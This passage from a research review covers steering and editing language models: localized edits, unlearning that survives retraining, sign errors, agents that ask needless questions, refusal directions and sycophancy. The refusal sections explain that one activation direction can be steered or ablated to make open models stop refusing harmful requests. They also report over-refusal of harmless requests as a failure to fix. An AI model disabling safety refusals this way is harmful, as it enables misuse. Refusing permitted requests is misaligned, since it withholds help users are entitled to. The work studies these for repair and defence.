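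The trained edits at the 16 located heads and at many of the random sets did about as well as the whole-model update. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, 5 matched the whole-model update, though none of those 5 had an accurate probe.

This is possible because every head adds its output to the residual stream, so a trained edit can use any of many heads to add a correction that later layers will read. A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the correction, but the edited head may have had nothing to do with the original false answers.

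A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 heads were responsible for truthfulness, and editing it always worked. If 5 in 24 of the others worked too, about 213 innocent heads would pass the same test. A researcher who picked a head at random and found that editing it worked would have only about a 1 in 214 chance of having found the responsible one. (A sample of 24 heads leaves a wide margin around these numbers.)

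A very local edit can fix a failure even when the cause is distributed. Wang and Veitch conclude that truthfulness doesn't seem to be localizable in Alpaca at all, yet one well-chosen edit at one head was enough to change it. This helps anyone trying to repair a failure with a distributed cause, but it also means that a successful local repair doesn't show that the cause was localized.

Their study covers one behaviour in one older model, and it didn't test whether the edits damaged unrelated abilities or survived later training. The located heads also kept a slight advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of ready-made answers instead of letting the model write its own. With ITI's cruder steering, the located heads were better, so location may still matter when only crude steering methods are available.

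### Forecasting whether steering will work

Knowing where information is found would still be useful if it helped researchers predict which interventions will succeed. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested whether it does, using 3,000 questions from nine datasets covering science, mathematics and common sense. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which is small by current standards.

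For each question, they calculated directions from the model's activations on correct and incorrect statements. They then added each direction at one of two layers, at several strengths, trying both to raise and to lower the answer margin, which is the log-probability of the desired answer minus that of a wrong one. They counted a direction as working if it moved the margin the intended way by more than a threshold, which they set so that only about 5% of responses to random directions would pass.

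The best type of direction worked for 13.1% of questions, compared with 9.5% for random directions. The random figure is above 5% largely because each direction had a chance both to raise and to lower the margin. Also requiring that a direction do no comparable damage to related questions or general knowledge reduced the figures to 12.3% and 8.9%. The gap was wider in two other small models, though most attempts failed in all three. The best directions worked for 32.0% of questions in Qwen3.5-2B-Base, against 8.6% for random ones at the same layer, and for 21.4% in Ministral-3-3B-Base, against 10.6%.

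Even these successes are only shifts in probability. When Jing and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B generate answers freely on a smaller set of questions, the learned directions corrected no wrong answers. In Qwen3.5-2B, with strong steering, the three types of learned direction together corrected 7 wrong answers and made 10 correct ones wrong.

The researchers then tried to predict which directions would work. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A predictor given the original answer margins and basic facts about each case, such as the dataset and layer, scored 0.686 on average across the different kinds of success and damage.

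They compared two additions to this predictor:

- Static localization describes the activations without intervening, for instance by measuring how cleanly they separate correct from incorrect statements. It raised the score to 0.688.
- A weak trial intervention adds the direction at a strength of 0.1 and records what happens. It raised the score to 0.848 for predicting the effects at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5.

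The same pattern appeared in each of the three models on 500 of the questions. With all the information combined, the predictor scored between 0.801 and 0.828. Static localization helped slightly more in Qwen3.5 and Ministral, adding 0.013 and 0.022, but the weak trial added more than 0.16 in every model.

It's not very surprising that a small push predicts the effect of a larger push in the same direction. The test was also somewhat unfair to localization, because Jing and colleagues had already used a pilot study to pick the two layers where steering moved the answers most. The test therefore didn't measure whether static localization can rule out bad layers. It did show that, once someone has a promising layer, examining its activations more closely does very little to predict which interventions will work there.

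On 100 new questions, the researchers needed only two weak trials per direction to choose a strength or decide not to intervene. When the aim was to lower the margin, this rule damaged related questions in 1.8% of cases, compared with 6.0% for a fixed strength. It avoided much of the damage by leaving the model unchanged 45% of the time.

### Removing knowledge so that it stays removed

The experiments so far mostly tested a change right after researchers made it, but the best argument for localization is about whether the change lasts. In the override example, the model outputs "Donald Trump" while layers 16 to 20 still favour "Joe Biden". This hardly matters for a routine update, but it could matter for unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge, such as someone's email address, from a trained model. If the address is still in the weights, further training or a differently worded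 question might bring it back.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing. In their experiments, editing the components that tracing selected often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worked worse. They think this is because tracing measures only effects on the final answer. It therefore tends to select the parts of the model that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, and to miss the earlier layers that look the fact up.

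To find the lookup layers for athletes and their sports, the researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, on the theory that the information enters the residual stream there. Then they fine-tuned those MLPs in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sport. They did the same with other sets of components, most of them the same size.

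All the selections can look reasonable when the edited models are asked only the original question. On multiple-choice questions, the lookup edits beat the others by more than 40% at producing the new answer. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This retraining brought back as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing and about 20% after lookup edits, the lowest figure for any selection.

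Probe results suggest this difference arose because the tracing-guided edits mostly hid the answer, while the lookup edits changed the information itself. After the tracing-guided edits, probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

This is good evidence that choosing the right location can make an edit last, but it comes from one narrow task. When Guo and colleagues tried the retraining test on other tasks, the models relearned the facts either too easily or hardly at all, whatever the researchers had edited, so those tests couldn't distinguish between the methods. The result also doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tried erasing facts but located them with tracing and didn't test whether the facts came back.

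Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores anything, so when a localized edit fails, the theory may be wrong or the researchers may have picked the wrong place. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by controlling where their models stored information. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, PANORAMA, divided the people into six groups, and trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the details. They let text about each group change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew which weights held its details.

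They then used several unlearning methods to remove some of the details, and used AUROC again to measure whether each method had changed the right weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, barely better than chance. Another method, which the researchers supplied with the exact locations of the weights to change, scored 0.915 and did less damage to the model's general abilities. Yet SimNPO was almost as effective at stopping the model from giving out the addresses. As with the edits in GPT-J, changing the output didn't require finding the right place.

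The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then asked for each forgotten address 200 times. Models treated with the informed method leaked the fewest addresses, those treated with SimNPO leaked more, and those treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, which try to locate the information first, leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, though, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the informed method did.

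This is stronger evidence for the benefit of knowing where information is stored than for the benefit of storing it compactly. The planted details were stored in individual weights scattered at random through most of the network, so they were widely distributed by the usual standards. The informed method succeeded because it had a complete list of those weights, which no developer has for an ordinary model.

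Evidence that localization reduces side effects is more mixed. Guo and colleagues found that lookup edits did slightly less damage to similar facts. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that a Qwen model lost less of its existing behaviour when training changed only the located layers. But EtCon's narrow edit did slightly worse on unrelated facts than the version that changed every weight.

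If information is hard to locate after training, developers could choose its location in advance. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that the developer knows which weights to change when someone asks for the data to be removed. That could work for personal records, which a developer can label before training, but it is much harder for a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

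## Two failures compared across five models each: wrong signs and needless questions

Most of the experiments so far compared many facts or questions inside one or two models. Two studies from 2026 each examined one narrow failure in five models, using the same procedure to search for its cause and trying the same fix on each model. Both teams wrote down their predictions in advance, which made it harder to explain away a failed fix.

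### One wrong sign in a long calculation

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical solutions that are correct except for a plus or minus sign. In one case, the model Qwen-2.5-72B had to find the determinant of a 4×4 grid of numbers. The determinant is a single number, and the usual method builds it from four products, combined with the signs plus, minus, plus, minus. Qwen got all four products right but wrote a minus before the third. That product was −120, so subtracting it added 120 instead of taking 120 away:

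- With the correct sign: 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83
- With Qwen's sign: 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323

The second task was integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign with each use. For example, x²eˣ − 2(xeˣ − eˣ) should end in + 2eˣ when multiplied out, but a model may write − 2eˣ.

Errors like these should be good candidates for a localized cause, because the mistake happens at one token and the rest of the calculation follows correctly from it. They came from five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters: Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The researchers kept a wrong answer only if its first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign. Including correct solutions for comparison, they had 1,000 cases for choosing layers and settings and 2,253 new cases for testing those choices.

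### Finding the layers that write the sign

For each case, the researchers gave the model its own solution up to the token before the sign. They then used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into logits as if that layer were the last. At each layer they recorded the lead, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus that of the other sign.

In the 323 case, minus led by 4.82 logits before any layer had run, because Qwen associates the closing bracket at that position with a following minus. This lead disappeared in the middle layers, and minus took a lasting lead only in about the last 5% of the network.

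Across the five models and two tasks, between 70% and 100% of the errors with a clear final lead had their largest lead in the last quarter of the layers. Only 26 of 703 such determinant errors were actually settled earlier. Correct signs also mostly appeared late, so the timing is related to writing signs in general, not specifically to errors.

Agarwal and colleagues call this localization, but it is loose, because the last quarter of Llama is 20 layers and any number of them could be responsible. To narrow this down, the researchers calculated how much each MLP layer added to the lead, and they named two or three late layers in each model as the main sources of the sign. These layers worked in two different ways.

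A fixed-sign layer pushes towards minus regardless of which sign the model writes. When Qwen wrote a wrong plus in a determinant, its layer 75 still favoured minus by 0.72 logits on average. Qwen often writes plus correctly because layer 77 pushes the other way. An amplifying layer strengthens whichever sign the model writes. Llama's layer 79 added 2.99 logits to plus when Llama wrote a wrong plus and 1.13 to minus when it wrote a wrong minus. The other models were less consistent. Gemma's layer 58 was a fixed-sign layer for determinant errors and an amplifying one for integrals.

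Every fixed-sign layer among these main writers pushed towards minus. The researchers suggest that this bias comes from ordinary mathematical writing, where a negative result is written "−67" but a positive one is just "67". They didn't measure this in any training text. They found that layer 78 already favoured minus in Qwen before chat training, and that chat training strengthened the bias. If the suggestion is right, a few layers learned a pattern that runs through most of written mathematics, and developers could not fix the failure by deleting a batch of bad examples.

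### The same intervention in five models

The researchers built a direction by subtracting the weights that produce the logit for "+" from the weights that produce the logit for "−". Moving activations along this direction makes "−" more probable and "+" less probable. They subtracted the direction from the outputs of two late layers, only at the token where the model was about to write the sign.

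Suppose a layer's output measures 2 along the direction. At strength 1, the intervention removes 2 and leaves 0. At strength 3, it removes 6 and leaves −4, so the layer now pushes towards plus twice as strongly as it originally pushed towards minus.

The table shows what happened at strength 3, both for minus signs that were wrong and for minus signs that were right.

| Model | Wrong minus flipped, determinants | Wrong minus flipped, integrals | Correct minus broken, determinants | Correct minus broken, integrals |
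|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 (35%) | 21 of 26 (81%) | 131 of 138 (95%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185 (34%) | 69 of 91 (76%) | 92 of 147 (63%) | 86 of 114 (75%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84 (39%) | 33 of 61 (54%) | 74 of 126 (59%) | 64 of 175 (37%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 13 of 35 (37%) | 66 of 159 (42%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 (3%) | 4 of 108 (4%) | 2 of 176 (1%) | 0 of 130 (0%) |

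On the new test cases alone, the share of wrong minus signs flipped ranged from 4% for Phi-4 to 93% for Llama on integrals, though that 93% is only 13 of 14 cases. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923, so the effect depends on the direction.

The flips are weaker evidence of repair than they look, because the researchers mostly checked only whether the sign changed. At high strengths, full solutions often ended without a readable answer, so the researchers couldn't measure at scale whether the final result became correct. They also left out errors whose lead was largest at or before layer 5, which removed 63 of Qwen's 102 wrong minus signs in determinants, including the one that turned 83 into 323.

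The damage to correct answers is a bigger problem. On determinants, in all four models that responded, the intervention broke a larger share of the correct minus signs than it flipped of the wrong ones. Suppose a Llama solution contains 20 minus signs, one of which is wrong. If they all behaved like the determinant signs in the table, applying the intervention to every one would have a 35% chance of flipping the wrong sign and would break about 18 of the 19 correct ones.

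This is hardly surprising, because the direction comes from the output weights for two symbols, and those weights contain nothing about which symbol is right in a particular calculation. The intervention pushes the model towards plus whether or not minus is an error. The one encouraging exception is Qwen on integrals, where the intervention flipped 13 of 35 wrong signs and broke none of the 50 correct ones.

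Another experiment supports the same conclusion. At Llama's layer 79, the researchers replaced the activations in failing runs with average activations from correct runs, which fixed 27 of 189 determinant errors. But when they averaged only over correct runs in which Llama had written the same sign as in the failing run, the replacement fixed 8 and on average strengthened the wrong sign. The apparent improvement came mainly from the mix of signs in the correct runs. The layer seems to do the same job in right and wrong solutions, so there is no faulty part to replace.

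### Why Phi-4 resists

Phi-4 was the best-localized model by the researchers' measure. Its largest lead came in the last quarter of the network in 97% of determinant errors and every integration error, but almost none of its signs flipped.

One reason is the size of Phi's leads. Its median lead for the wrong sign in determinants was 17.8 logits, which makes the wrong sign about 50 million times as probable as the right one. The medians were roughly 5.5 to 7.5 logits for Gemma, Llama and Qwen on most of the tasks, and 0.5 to 3 for Mistral. The intervention cut Phi's lead on wrong minus signs in determinants by 8.8 logits on average, more than in any other model and almost twice as much as in Llama, but a cut of that size would still leave 9 logits of a 17.8-logit lead.

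The other reason is that about 15 of Phi's MLP layers contribute to the sign, and the two layers in the intervention supply only 19% of that contribution in determinants. Replacing the outputs of all 15 layers with average outputs lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits. The researchers conclude that Phi writes the sign redundantly.

That many layers contribute seems clear. Whether they back one another up is less certain. On the new determinant cases, the two layers in the intervention contributed about 1.7 and 1.2 logits to the lead. Subtracting three times their contribution should therefore lower the lead by about 8.5 logits if effects simply add up, and the measured average was 8.0. (Layer 39, one of the two, is the model's last, so little remained that could have compensated.)

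The test on all 15 layers also has a weakness. Nearly nine in ten of Phi's sign errors were wrong minus signs. If the average outputs came from runs like these, they would also push towards minus, and substituting them would leave much of that push in place. In a related test on determinants, removing five layers chosen for their role in writing the sign lowered Phi's lead by 0.19 logits, while removing random sets of five lowered it by 2.70. That result is hard to reconcile with any simple account of which layers matter.

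Qwen is a clearer example of several layers contributing together. On determinants, removing the direction from the most important layer lowered the lead by 0.46 logits, while removing it from five layers lowered the lead by 2.52. Five times the single-layer drop is 2.3, the most that simple addition would give, so the layers' contributions mostly add up and backup between layers explains little of the difference.

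A model can represent information in one or two directions while spreading the related computation across many components. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines a small internal state that a model updates as it calculates with mathematical groups. One or two directions were enough to capture the state. For the group Q8, removing a single attention connection eliminated 94% of the measured effect on the next step. For another group, D8, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and removing four connections together eliminated about 69%. Phi's sign errors follow a similar pattern, with many layers writing along one direction.

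Subtracting that direction once after the last layer, at a strength above 1, would flip the sign in Phi or any other model. But this would be no better than an instruction to replace every minus with a plus. Even in the two late layers, a high enough strength worked. At strength 12, changing layer 39 alone flipped 29 of 40 integration errors.

So Phi only partly supports the study's title. Its errors are localized in that they appear late, but 15 layers is a distributed cause by most standards, and a fix aimed at two of them failed. This is consistent with distributed causes being harder to fix, but with only one resistant model, we can't separate the effect of the number of layers from that of the size of the lead. Mistral suggests that the lead matters a good deal. Removing its five chosen layers together lowered the average lead by only about 0.3 logits on either task, yet Mistral was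 among the easiest models to flip because its leads were so small. A developer can calculate the size of a lead from the model's output probabilities without locating the cause of the error.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose that fixed-sign layers respond to the intervention while amplifying layers resist it, but their results fit this poorly. On both tasks, the intervention flipped wrong signs more often in Llama, which has the clearest amplifying layer of the five models, than in Qwen, the clearest fixed-sign model.

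Before testing each model on the new cases, the researchers recorded six predictions with numerical pass marks. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 passed, five narrowly missed and one clearly failed. Four of the near misses came from Gemma, because the layers chosen in advance were not the strongest on the new cases. Phi passed all six, including the prediction that the intervention would flip no more than 10% of its errors. The pass marks came from the first batch of cases, so Phi's results are good evidence that its resistance is repeatable, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted it from the location of the layers.

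### Agents that ask about clear requests

Phi-4 also took part in the second study, on a different failure, and there it was the easiest of the five models to change.

*Human Interventions as Labels* concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user. In one example, a user writes, "Ship the draft addressed to Sam." The agent sees a workspace with three items, only one of which is a draft addressed to Sam, but it still asks which draft the user means. The researchers paired every such case with one that had the same request but a different workspace, where the request was ambiguous. A good fix should remove the needless questions and keep the useful ones.

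The researchers needed models that sometimes asked needless questions and sometimes acted directly, so they could compare the two behaviours. Only five of 13 model families qualified: Qwen2.5-3B, gemma-2-2b, OLMo-3-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Phi-4. The first four asked needless questions on roughly 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on roughly 36%.

The researchers trained probes on activations at the last token before the reply to predict whether the model was about to ask a question. They then moved the activation along the direction given by the probe's weights, in two ways. For example, if the activation averages 10 along this direction when the model asks and 2 when it acts, the milder change sets it to 2, and the stronger change moves it the same distance again, to −6.

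The stronger change turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. In Qwen, 95% of the changed replies acted on the right item. The milder change worked on only 12% to 20% of the questions in four models and on 75% in Phi-4. When the researchers applied the milder change using random directions, it turned none of the questions into actions at the chosen layers. The high figures depend on pushing the activation well past its usual range, and the researchers did not test random directions at that strength.

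Phi-4's figures come from only 24 questions. Still, all 24 of its needless questions disappeared, while about 96% of its wrong minus signs remained, so how easily a failure can be fixed doesn't depend only on the model. Phi-4's needless questions may have been easy to remove because its tendency to ask them was weaker to begin with.

### A correct reading that the model doesn't use

The researchers trained a second probe to test whether models ask needless questions because they misread clear requests as ambiguous. In four of the five models, the probe's reading was "clear" and almost the same whether the model went on to ask or to act. In Qwen, the average scores were −2.22 before asking and −2.65 before acting, where any negative score means that the request is clear.

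Pushing this reading further towards "clear" removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma, the two models given this test. These models already represent the request as clear when they ask, so training them to recognise ambiguity better would target a part that already works. Phi-4 was again the exception. Its scores averaged −12 before asking and −41 before acting, so its questions seem to reflect some uncertainty about the request.

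This unused reading provides a way to tell when a correction is needed, which the sign intervention lacked. In Qwen, the researchers changed the activation only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other that the model was about to ask a question. In three runs of 200 episodes each, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Qwen lost only two to four of about 93 useful questions per run, but it also acted on a few more ambiguous requests without asking. Telling Qwen in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made its performance worse in all three runs.

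The located direction mattered less than this condition. With the milder change in gemma, a direction taken from the difference between instructions to always ask and instructions to never ask flipped all 76 needless questions, while the direction from the probe flipped 9.

### Fine-tuning the located layers or all of them

Steering requires extra software whenever the model runs, so the researchers also tried to make the correction permanent. They trained two LoRA updates on the same examples with the same settings. One could change only a band of layers around the place where steering had worked. The other could change every layer, which is the usual approach and doesn't require finding the cause first.

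An update passed if it at least halved both a simulated supervisor's interventions and that supervisor's total workload, eliminated no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions, and lowered the score on a test of general ability by no more than 5 points.

| Model | Needless questions flipped by strong steering | Runs passed, located layers only | Runs passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
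| gemma-2-2b | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The narrow update won clearly in one model, lost in three and had mixed results in Phi-4. In total it passed 4 of 13 runs, compared with 9 of 13 for the update that could change every layer. Steering worked well in all five models and did not predict which would benefit from a narrow update.

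The narrow update worked well on Qwen, though. It had 3.3 million trainable weights, compared with 15 million for the broad one, and reduced the supervisor's workload by about 85%. The broad update reduced the workload nearly as much, but Qwen also lost 11 to 14 useful questions per run and began asking again about things the user had just answered.

In gemma and Mistral-Nemo, by contrast, the narrow update mostly taught the model to stop asking. Gemma then acted on all 100 ambiguous requests as well as all 100 clear ones. With only three trainable layers, gemma didn't learn the correction at all, and with 8 to 12 it learned never to ask. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones, which Qwen learned with 8 of 36. A simple rule such as "never ask" apparently takes fewer layers to learn than a conditional one, so confining the change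 to a few layers can make its side effects worse.

Phi-4's mixed result is partly due to the scoring. The supervisor's workload is the number of episodes watched plus twice the number of interventions, divided by the total number of episodes. In the first run, the supervisor watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, which gives (61 + 20) / 200 = 0.405. After the narrow update, total failures fell from 28 to 10, but the workload fell by only 28% because most of it was watching. The first run failed only because of this small drop in workload. The second run also lost 11 useful questions, one more than allowed, and the third met every requirement.

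### Two attempts to predict which update would work

After testing Qwen and gemma, the researchers thought they could explain the difference. In gemma, the direction for asking overlapped strongly with the direction taken from the always-ask and never-ask instructions (a cosine of 0.52, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). In Qwen, the cosine was only 0.12. They reasoned that a narrow update could change asking cleanly only when the two directions were separate, and they recorded this as a rule for new models.

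OLMo-3 had an overlap of 0.07, lower than Qwen's, so the rule predicted that the narrow update would pass and the broad one would fail. The opposite happened in all three runs.

The researchers then added a second rule because steering had worked best about halfway through OLMo-3 but much later in Qwen and gemma. This rule predicted that a narrow update in the middle of a network would eliminate too many useful questions. Both rules correctly predicted failure in Mistral-Nemo. For Phi-4, the overlap rule predicted a full pass, while the depth rule predicted the loss of too many useful questions. Both predictions were wrong, since Phi-4 kept enough of its questions in the first run but missed the workload target. The researchers had agreed beforehand to stop if their rules failed, and they didn't propose a third.

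The case against the depth rule is weaker than they suggest. Phi-4's second run lost too many useful questions, as the depth rule predicted, while its third run passed everything, as the overlap rule predicted. The model's results vary too much from run to run to show which rule is better. The evidence that the overlap rule fails in OLMo-3 is much stronger.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about prediction. Across several model families and datasets, simple measures of how well a direction separates two groups of activations strongly predicted how well steering would work. The researchers used only one steering method and acknowledge that a third factor could explain the correlation. They also predicted the success of temporary steering, not of a lasting change to the weights.

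Good separation doesn't guarantee that steering will work, either. In the study of needless questions, probes could predict the model's decision well before the layers where steering could change it. In Qwen, steering flipped no decisions at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. A quick trial at each layer was enough to find where steering worked, much as weak trial interventions outperformed static measurements in Jing and colleagues' experiments.

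### A failure outside the model

The researchers had first planned to study repeated questions rather than needless ones. In three models, agents asked a useful question, received the answer and then asked again in 45% to 67% of episodes. Before searching the weights for a cause, the researchers checked the surrounding software and found that it didn't show the agent its own earlier question. Once they included that question in the prompt, the repeated asking stopped in both models they tested.

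This was the easiest fix in either study and required no analysis of the model's internals. Fine-tuning might have hidden the symptom by teaching agents never to ask twice, even when a second question was reasonable. The same symptom can also come from the weights. After the broad update, Qwen repeated its question in 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, even though the software now showed it what it had already asked. A developer who sees only the repeated question can't tell which cause is responsible.

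### What single-token failures leave open

Both teams chose failures that depend on one token. A sign is plus or minus, and the agent's reply begins with either a request for information or an action, so the teams knew exactly where to measure and intervene. The tasks were also small and artificial. One study used generated algebra and calculus problems, and the other used three-item workspaces. Neither team tested whether its fixes would still work after further training.

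All the models had 2 to 72 billion parameters and were open, because researchers can't inspect the activations of closed commercial models. Agarwal and colleagues also ran a 675-billion-parameter model on a harder determinant task and found that 39 of 51 sign errors also peaked late, but the interventions would have cost too much to run. The needless-question results exclude every model that always asked or never asked, and these may be the models that most need a fix.

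Many failures don't happen at a single token. A sycophantic answer can begin with accurate facts, soften a criticism in the middle and end by agreeing with the user. A fix would have to change the whole answer without making the model disagree with users who are right.

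## Refusal and sycophancy: behaviours that one direction can move

Researchers have run similar experiments on refusal and sycophancy, some of them on the same model, and found less of a contrast than the two behaviours' reputations suggest. Researchers often cite refusal as a behaviour with a narrow mechanism and sycophancy as one with many causes. On that view, if narrow mechanisms are easier to repair, developers should find it easier to stop a model refusing harmless requests than to stop it flattering its users.

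### One direction and eleven kinds of refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether this also holds for refusals unrelated to safety. A model may decline a request because it is too vague, requires an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person with a body and a past. They sorted requests from four benchmarks into 11 categories and tested three chat models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each category, they averaged a model's activations over 32 requests it should decline and over 32 harmless ones, then took the difference. If all refusals relied on the same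 direction, the 11 differences should point in nearly the same direction.

In Gemma-2-9B-it, different categories of refusal had different directions. The cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Sampling error can't explain this, because directions calculated from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another, as did those for vague or impossible requests.

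The researchers then steered each model along each direction on 200 requests, 100 that it should have refused and 100 that were harmless. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 directions work like a single control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

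The figures at the highest strength are poor evidence for this, because any intervention that makes a model refuse everything would get the same scores, so the weaker settings are more informative. At the lowest strength, the 11 directions gave Gemma refusal rates of 89% to 97% and over-refusal rates of 20% to 29%. At three times that strength, refusal rates were still close together, at 91% to 99%, but over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%. Much of this spread is because some directions act more strongly than others. The trade-offs are similar but not identical, since over-refusal still ranged from 65% to 88% where the refusal rate was exactly 98%.

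It is also unclear whether weak steering improved anything. Joad and colleagues say they chose the requests so that each unsteered model would refuse half of the harmless ones, which would make Gemma's 20% to 29% a large improvement. But their detailed results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show that the unsteered model refused only 26% of them. If unsteered Gemma's refusal rate was similarly low, weak steering made little or no difference.

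The directions differed more clearly in how they made the model refuse. When the researchers asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it reply that it was an AI and incapable of theft. The direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it didn't understand. In a test of 25 requests, every refusal that the first direction produced in Gemma cited the model's limitations. The pattern was weaker in Llama and in Qwen-7B-Chat, where the same direction more often produced refusals on safety grounds.

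To see why different directions have such similar effects, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an added network that breaks each activation into a few active features from a list of thousands. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384 in a layer) whose activity best distinguished refused requests from answered ones. In each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. Others appeared on one or a few lists and matched particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Refusal therefore seems to involve a core of features shared across categories, along with more specialised ones.

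The shared core may be smaller than it looks from these numbers. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison, so a feature that those requests rarely activated had a good chance of appearing on all ten lists.

### Recognising harm and refusing

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit. Even five dimensions together did not reliably capture refusal in general contexts, although one was enough to steer refusals that come from safety training. For those refusals, several distinct directions worked about equally well.

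The refusals a developer needs to fix are the needless ones, such as declining to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. The model may have represented that request as harmful, or it may have represented it as harmless and refused anyway. Several research groups have found that models represent harm and refusal separately, so these are different faults. For example, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found in *Minionese* that a model can register a request as harmful in its activations and still not refuse.

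An appendix to the study by Joad and colleagues helps to separate refusal from harm. Researchers usually find a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmless requests that it answered, so the two groups differ in harm as well as in refusal. To hold harm constant, the study also compared harmless requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered. In Gemma, the resulting direction for needless refusals had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual direction. Joad and colleagues infer that the usual direction reflects the difference between harmful and harmless requests rather than a general direction for refusing.

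The exact figure is uncertain, because the cosine rose to 0.39 when the researchers took the usual direction from a different dataset, and the direction for needless refusals was less stable than the others. One of the 11 main categories is labelled over-refusal, but its direction apparently came from the unsafe requests in a benchmark on over-refusal, so it doesn't resolve this uncertainty.

The distinction matters because steering along one direction moves every request by the same amount. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along the refusal direction exceeds 5. The question about the frozen process scores 6, an openly harmful request scores 9, and a harmful request in innocent wording also scores 6. If we subtract 2 from every score, the model answers the question about the process and still refuses the openly harmful request, but it also answers the disguised one. No other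 amount would work better, because the question and the disguised request have the same score and always end up on the same side of the threshold.

A repair therefore needs other information to distinguish the two requests. A separate direction for needless refusals might supply it, but Joad and colleagues report steering results only for the other 11 directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) is less encouraging, because it found partial support for the hypothesis that no single direction captures over-refusal across different tasks.

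*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* also describes training remedies, including fine-tuning on harmless requests that models tend to refuse and teaching models to distinguish them from harmful ones. Kim and Kim (2026), cited by Joad and colleagues, trained models on explanations of why they should refuse instead of on stock refusals. This reduced needless refusals while preserving safety. These remedies are meant to change which requests a model refuses, whereas a single control can only change how readily it refuses all of them.

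### Easy to adjust and easy to undo

When refusal depends on a compact mechanism, developers can quickly make a cautious model more permissive. Anyone who can alter an open model can do the same, including people who want it to answer harmful requests. Joad and colleagues warn of this misuse and consider steering unsuitable as a principled safety mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues had already pointed out that further fine-tuning can cheaply undo refusal training. If refusal depended on many independent mechanisms, it would be harder for developers to tune and for attackers to disable.

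How fragile refusal is depends on how completely one direction governs it, and Joad and colleagues' evidence on this is inconsistent. They write that ablating the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while 30% to 50% of refusals of vague, impossible or similar requests remained. But on a pooled set of requests that each model had originally refused, ablating that direction changed only 2% to 14% of the refusals, depending on the model.

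Their evidence that ablation removes needless refusals is also weak. They report that these refusals fell almost to zero, but an appendix describes a version of the test in which the model had already answered all the harmless requests, so there were no needless refusals to remove.

### Attention heads that respond to doubt

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of sycophancy that is easy to count. A model answers a question correctly, the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. In one example, the question was whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans. The correct answer is humans, but after the user expressed doubt, the model apologised and chose *Stegosaurus*.

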